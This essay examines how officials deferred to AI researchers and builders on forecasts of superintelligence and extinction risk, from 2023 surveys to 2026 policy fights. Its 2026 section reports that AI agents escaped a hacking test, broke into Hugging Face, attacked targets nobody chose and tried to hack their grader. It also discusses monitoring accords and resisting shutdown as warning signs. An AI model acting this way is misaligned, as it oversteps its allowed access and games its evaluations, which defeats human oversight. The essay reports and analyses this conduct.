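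An official who deferred to AI researchers in 2023 could have told a minister that they gave human-level machines an even chance by 2047, or by 2116, and cited the same survey for either date. The earlier date would justify preparing for superintelligence now, while the later one might justify leaving it to a later generation. Even in the slower forecast, researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2037, according to ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*.

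In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the surveys, published in October 2025, Grace accepted that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". She defended collecting them because any policy on AI involves a guess about the future, and a large group of fairly well-informed people probably guesses better than whoever is in charge. This seems right, but it supports using the surveys as rough estimates and would not have justified the White House's forecast of "very unlikely" within 20 years.

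The surveys may also miss some of the best-informed builders. About 10 per cent of those invited answered the fourth survey, and the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to invite.

### A forecasting tournament

Professional forecasters have a different claim to be heard, based on their record of prediction. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 "superforecasters" and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually good at predicting short-term events across subjects. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and not all of the AI experts were builders. Participants debated in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasoning.

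By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
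| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, but the experts were less surprised. Suppose that in 2022 an official trusted the two groups equally about AI progress. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so on that evidence alone the official should now trust the experts 3.7 times as much. All four results together also favour the experts, but by far less than the roughly 65 to 1 given by multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying treats the results as separate surprises, when they had largely the same cause, the rapid improvement of large language models.

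It does so only for AI. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen, so this is weak evidence that they would work for AI.

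The institute now runs a continuing panel of AI experts. In 2026 it reported that recent scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. According to Portfolio, the median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. On this evidence, officials shouldn't assume that more cautious experts are more accurate, although the companies' leaders have an obvious reason to promise a lot.

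However, a benchmark is a narrow test. A machine can solve hard programming problems without being able to do a programmer's job, which involves finding out what customers want and maintaining old code. The tournament and the panel show that people underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but not yet whether they have underestimated how soon it will match a person at everything.

On one tournament question, experts gave a 9 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and superforecasters gave 1 per cent.

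### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom guessed that Go programs might beat the human champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Bostrom's estimate was far too long, and people in the field made the same mistake. Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired in 2014 that beating a top human player would take perhaps ten years.

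On this question the philosopher did no worse than a builder who had worked on the problem for years. Neither foresaw how much difference deep neural networks would make to the game. Bostrom's mistake also counts against the idea that he exaggerated the pace of AI to make people afraid. Armstrong and Sotala had a different criticism of a paper he wrote in 1998, which estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power. They pointed out that such estimates work only if turning fast computers into intelligent ones requires no new ideas.

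Yudkowsky's early record is worse. In 2001 he expected the small team at his institute to build an AI that would improve itself beyond human ability, probably by about 2010. He thought people would do this by understanding how intelligence works and deliberately designing a mind, and he had little faith in neural networks, which learn from data in ways their makers don't fully understand. The most capable systems instead came from companies that trained very large neural networks at enormous expense. Yudkowsky has since disowned much of what he wrote in those years, but officials in 2009 would have been right to doubt that he knew how AI would develop.

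Yudkowsky's present argument for danger depends partly on neural networks, a method he did not expect. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the book he wrote with Nate Soares, in which they argue that because people "grow" neural networks, engineers can't inspect a system's plans. A sceptic may find it suspicious that Yudkowsky changed his mind about how AI would work but kept his conclusion. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the core of the argument applies to any machine that plans well towards a goal, however people make it. But then whether he predicted the method correctly is hardly a test of the argument.

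Kurzweil has been the most willing to give dates. He has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires convincing people in conversation that it is human, and he puts the singularity at about 2045. Language models have already fooled many people in short conversations, but a bet Kurzweil made on his prediction requires a harder test, with interviews lasting hours.

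Armstrong and Sotala did approve of Kurzweil making smaller predictions along the way that people can check. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was one of the five cases they examined with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Armstrong recruited volunteers to assess its forecasts for 2009, and they judged about as many false as true. That is a mediocre record, although many of the forecasts were specific and made ten years ahead.

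Kurzweil was the AAAI panel's main example when it objected to "radical views" in 2009. AI researchers' own forecasts have since moved much closer to those of the futurists. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is now three years later than the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task. These are different events, and both forecasts may be wrong, but a panel today would find it hard to call his timing radical. None of his dates supports his confidence that the result will be wonderful.

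### Estimates of extinction

AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2023. In the December 2024 survey, the median was 10 per cent and the average was 18 per cent. When Grace and her colleagues combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

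Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone would build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. He thought people could use almost any answer to such questions to support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully, and he wanted funding for researchers to do that properly.

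His point about assumptions is correct for some of the questions. If a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone will ever build such machines, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do, the overall chance is 5 per cent. A newspaper that reported 10 per cent would double it. But Grace and her colleagues also asked about the effect of "future AI advances" without assuming that such machines would be built, and the median was still 5 per cent in 2023, so the assumption doesn't explain the result.

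Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without describing how it would happen. In a separate experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She may be right about the AI researchers, but a judgment based on evidence shouldn't depend that much on the form of the question.

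AI Impacts has had funding from effective altruists, who pay a lot of attention to AI risk, so critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to answer its survey. Grace and her colleagues had not mentioned risk in the invitation. Researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the result did not come from researchers who were already worried, but it also supports Dietterich, since people who have hardly thought about a subject can't have analysed it carefully.

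The surveys can test JASON's claim that most computer scientists considered fears of an existential threat uninformed. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, for instance human extinction. Someone who believes that can hardly consider the fears uninformed. Grace's best reason for asking the question is that governments had taken comfort from researchers' supposed confidence, when most researchers were not confident.

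#### Does accuracy help?

The 2022 tournament was a chance to see whether better forecasters were more or less worried. The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For extinction caused by AI, the median AI expert gave 3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. The organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the groups' estimates closer, but in most categories of risk it did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

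The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest. The experts were less wrong about AI progress, and the superforecasters had proved themselves on other subjects, but neither record shows which group was right about extinction.

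This isn't very surprising. To predict a test score, forecasters need to know how quickly scores have been rising and how much companies will spend. To predict extinction, they also need to know what goals a superintelligence would have and whether people could stop it, which nobody has learned from test scores. A forecaster who expected faster progress could reasonably be more afraid because people would have less time to prepare, but another might expect the same progress and think safety would be easy.

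Waiting to see which side is right won't help much either. In a later study by the institute, a group of worried experts gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Suppose an official trusts both groups equally and, for simplicity, spreads each group's risk evenly over 75 years. The worried group's forecast then implies a 97 per cent chance of no catastrophe in the first ten years, and the sceptics' forecast implies nearly 100 per cent. If those ten years pass without a catastrophe, the official's trust in the sceptics should rise from 50 per cent to just under 51.

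Quiet years are even weaker evidence than this suggests. The worried experts expect most of the risk to come after machines have become much more capable, so both sides would predict a safe decade before then. The two groups therefore looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Such questions have to concern events that would come well before any catastrophe, such as AI systems beginning to resist being shut down or to hide what they are doing.

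## When leading builders began to warn, 2023 to 2026

If officials deferred to AI practitioners because practitioners understand the technology, they should have become more worried when leading practitioners did. In 2023, some of the most respected researchers in the field said that AI might cause human extinction, and Britain's prime minister cited their warnings as a reason to act. In 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies asked for slower progress, and the American president refused.

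The test is imperfect because AI researchers as a whole had hardly changed their minds about the danger. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023. By 2023, researchers had changed their forecasts of when machines would match people, and the group willing to talk about the danger in public had changed too.

### Hinton's change of mind

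Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google and regretted his life's work. A few days later, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He thought they were already very close.

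Brown recorded Hinton's reasons for warning about AI in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But language models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain and seemed to know a thousand times as much as any one person. A model could also share what it learned with all its copies immediately, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics needs a long and painful process to teach it to someone else.

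These reasons come from a builder's experience, and they support the first step of the superintelligence argument, that machines may become more intelligent than people. Bostrom's 2014 book had already listed easy copying and shared memories among the advantages of digital minds, but nobody had built the machines he described. Hinton was describing products already on sale.

Hinton's reasons for expecting danger were much closer to Bostrom's. He worried that people would let AI systems set their own subgoals, and that a system would soon realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal" because control helps with almost everything else. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in plainer words. In November 2026 Hinton also put the orthogonality thesis plainly, saying that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things.

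In May 2023 Hinton had new evidence about how capable machines were, but little about what goals they would have. No system he had worked on had tried to take control of anything. He had no more experience to draw on about machines' goals than Bostrom did, and an official who was convinced by Hinton on this point could have accepted it from Bostrom nine years earlier.

### The extinction statement

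On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories who worked in AI.

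The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was a single sentence with no argument, date or proposal, so anyone it persuaded was relying on the signatures. The organisers seem to have understood this. On the statement's web page, they labelled each signatory either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were in the first group, but Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI without being a researcher, was in the second. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn" and mentioned further down that philosophers and physicists had also signed.

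For years AI researchers had complained that the people who worried about superintelligence did not work in AI. The Center for AI Safety responded by finding worried people who did. This was good tactics, and it corrected the record, since Brooks's remark about who was worried had been false even in 2017. But the Center also conceded that the public should judge the warning by who was giving it.

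### Why Sunak acted

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the statement in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023 and attributed it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed dangers including weapons, fraud and cyber-attacks. He said that humanity could completely lose control of a superintelligence in "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

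He gave two reasons for acting on risks that he called uncertain and unlikely. The first was that the consequences would be incredibly serious. The EU expert group had made the same argument in its 2018 draft, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone's credentials. The second was deference to the technology's developers. When so many of the biggest ones were warning about the risks, he said, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

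This is close to what the test predicts. But Britain said in its 2021 National AI Strategy, before ChatGPT and before Hinton changed his mind, that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. The builders' warnings can't have caused that, though they may have made it easier for a prime minister to say the same thing in a major speech and to spend money on it.

Sunak did not defer on everything. He acknowledged that "some experts think it will never happen at all", and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He also refused to let the companies go on "marking their own homework", because they had incentives to compete and did not always understand what their models could do. Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce to examine AI models, and he announced an AI Safety Institute to continue the work. He planned no law, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something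 they did not yet fully understand.

Some doubted that he had listened to the right people. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, replied that we know from mathematics that extrapolation is "a very inexact process". That is a fair warning about long-range forecasts, including reassuring ones. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, others complained that the government was still focusing on speculative catastrophes and neglecting the harm AI was already doing. Critics had said the same about Bostrom, so the endorsement of several hundred practitioners had not settled the dispute about priorities.

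Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak had proposed an international panel to report on the science of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Bengio chaired the resulting report. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, found that expert opinion on the risk of losing control of AI varied greatly. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. On this question, Bengio's panel could not give governments a view that most scientists shared, as the climate panel can on climate change.

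### The builders who disagreed

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign the statement (IT Brew, 2023). He told the BBC that June that people who feared an AI takeover were projecting human nature onto machines, much as he had said in reply to Kissinger. He also compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets had not been invented then, and engineers eventually made them very safe.

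Hinton's point about subgoals answers the first objection, because a machine with no urge to dominate could still seek control as a means to another goal. The turbojet comparison is a better argument. It resembles Littman's airbag comparison but adds an actual case in which safety came with experience. But engineers could test jet engines on the ground and learn from failures in flight. If a superintelligence resisted correction, its makers might not get to try again.

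Andrew Ng had compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. If governments required expensive licences and tests, only the biggest companies could afford them. The Los Angeles Times (2023) had asked on the day of the statement whether it was a marketing ploy.

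Ng's theory did not fit Hinton, who replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, or Bengio, who was a university professor. It could still fit Altman and Amodei, whose companies might well have gained from strict rules, but a claim that benefits a company can still be true. Ng's charge also applies to people who played down the danger, since LeCun's employer, Meta, gave away its AI models and would have suffered from rules against doing so.

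The three men who shared the Turing Award for neural networks therefore gave governments two different answers. Officials could no longer simply adopt the view of the most distinguished builders.

Two builders' answers can be informative even when they disagree. Suppose an official starts with a 10 per cent estimate of danger and consults two builders who have investigated separately. One warns and the other reassures. If builders miss a real danger 60 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 20 per cent of the time, the chance that one particular builder warns and the other reassures is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if there is danger, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if there is none. The official should raise the estimate to about 14 per cent. If builders miss a danger only 20 per cent of the time, with the same rate of false alarms, the two answers cancel out and the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

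### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of AI development. Hinton briefed members of Congress in September. On 28 September he and Bengio published a paper on the risks with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others.

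The most detailed proposal came from the head of a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves AI models. He had two reasons:

- AI progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them.
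- In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet.

The first of these is the early part of the intelligence explosion that Good described. The AAAI panel had doubted in 2009 that such an explosion would happen, and now the head of an AI company reported that something like it had begun at his firm.

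The second was a kind of evidence that Bostrom and Hinton had lacked, about what AI systems do when they pursue a goal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that month, later explained that the models broke in because they thought Hugging Face might have useful information. They didn't need a desire for conquest to do this. Their self-sacrifice also fits Bostrom's argument that a machine values its own survival only as a means to its goal.

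But Brooks could claim some support too. He had predicted that mildly troublesome machines would arrive long before dangerous ones, and Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. People did get a warning, but they disagreed about whether there was time to learn from it. If Amodei was right about the 6 to 12 months, there was very little time.

Amodei also thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compared studying them for signs of danger to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thus accepted a version of LeCun's objection for 2023 but rejected it for 2026, when models had become what he called a gold mine of insight. He did see value in some early research. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the White House committee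 discussed in its report.

Amodei did not simply adopt Bostrom's view. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on in January, he wrote that we were "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but he described much of the earlier doomerism as "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". AI researchers had once described everyone who was worried that way, and Amodei now used the description to separate himself from others who shared his concern.

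He also disagreed with them on technical grounds, because he thought they relied on a hidden assumption that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter objected that this was "a carefully argued conclusion", not an assumption. The commenter has a point about Bostrom's camp, which had given reasons. But a builder's experience of how real systems behave is relevant to whether those reasons apply, and this was one of the strongest grounds for consulting builders.

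#### Agreement and self-interest

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to match Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Amodei's second step was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and his third was to attempt coordination with authoritarian governments. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

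Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentioned that the essay could be read as marketing for the sale, though he took Amodei's worries at face value. He also thought Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier. Amodei had written that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A suspicious rival would expect a company in the lead to propose this.

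*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over those they leave out, so the warning is weak evidence either way. The employees who signed the July letter are somewhat better witnesses, although many people at AI companies own shares and would also gain if their employer kept its lead.

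### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected new guardrails and a slowdown. According to Alberto, his reason was that "whoever wins AI wins". He did not say that Hinton and Amodei had misunderstood the technology, or that other builders understood it better.

On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

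- the companies monitor their models during training and use, partly to make sure that they do not hack into other systems
- an internal team checks that the monitoring works
- an outside auditor checks it again
- an independent committee of each company's board reviews the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The same afternoon, according to Basu, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before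 the company's models began hacking outside systems. Managers had also overruled engineers' warnings before the Challenger disaster. Under the accord, a company's own managers and board would still decide how to respond to safety warnings.

Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the White House wanted a term that captured the technology's promise and rapid progress. Ten years earlier, an official who used the word risked sounding like a science fiction fan. By October 2026 it was the government's name for all AI, including chatbots, so using it no longer implied belief in Bostrom's argument.

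The administration did respond to the danger. In June it had created a voluntary scheme for examining the most advanced models before release, apparently because of their capacity for cyber-attacks. The accord's rule about hacking is an obvious response to Hugging Face. The White House also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed as a step towards the international coordination he wanted.

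CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which had 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These deadlines were for auditing AI models and did not limit how fast anyone could improve them.

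Congress and the EU heard directly from people worried about AI. The day after the accord, Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He had worked at OpenAI as a forecaster and resigned partly because he doubted that it would behave responsibly. In November Hinton was due to brief the leaders of all 27 EU countries in Dublin. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) reported that he would share the opening session with Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, who was to speak about Europe's competitiveness.

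Hinton said he would tell the leaders that machines might outsmart people within 18 months. He had been saying ten years until he heard Christiano's lectures. Because he was repeating Christiano's estimate, hearing it from a Nobel laureate would have given the leaders much less new evidence than a second investigation. In September Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had dismissed Hinton's 10 per cent figure for the risk of extinction as "not grounded on science". That criticism of the number is fair, but there is no scientific basis for a reassuring number either, and Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies hurry.

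Amodei published a second essay the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with an outline for legislation that included speed limits on AI systems that improve AI systems. He reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, but he still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

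### Skill or a convenient conclusion?

One could read these events as showing that officials had never cared about skill and followed builders only as long as doing so demanded little of them. In 2016 builders told them that superintelligence was distant, which let governments focus on other matters. In 2023 builders asked only for the risk to be a priority, and Sunak could respond with an institute and a summit. In 2026 they asked for something far more demanding, and the president refused.

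But a sincere official could have acted the same way, because accepting an expert's estimate of a risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept the expert's policy. An official might believe Amodei about the danger and still think that a slowdown would give the lead to a less careful China. Whether to slow down is a political decision.

The officials had also changed between 2023 and 2026. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, long before the Hugging Face incident. The change of government explains the difference between 2023 and 2026 at least as well as a change in how officials treated experts. Visible progress in AI partly explains what happened in 2023, when any minister could open ChatGPT and see the improvement, but it doesn't explain what happened in 2026, when AI systems were far more capable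 and had started breaking into other companies' computers.

Public opinion doesn't explain the refusal well either, since Trump wasn't giving voters what they said they wanted. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polls in which 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. But Wiblin is campaigning for such rules, and people often tell pollsters they want things they don't vote on. He ranked AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the Republicans' heavy losses in November's elections.

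Officials' treatment of self-interest is better evidence that they deferred to builders when it was convenient. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned in 2026 that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would serve as a "moat" against competitors. He was right to raise this, and his agency was also investigating the companies. But the White House committee of 2016 had relied on a reassuring consensus that it credited to the private sector, without asking what the private sector stood to gain from it. These were different people in different administrations, so no individual applied a double standard, but the effect was that officials questioned builders' motives when they asked for restraint and not when they offered reassurance.

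The accord has a similar problem. The administration trusted AI companies to monitor their own systems, which makes sense only if the companies know what they are doing. Two of the people it trusted, Amodei and Altman, had said that month that their industry was moving too fast. Trump could have cited Huang, who sat beside him at the signing and said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict", but he would have had to explain why a chipmaker was a better judge of AI models than the people who train them.
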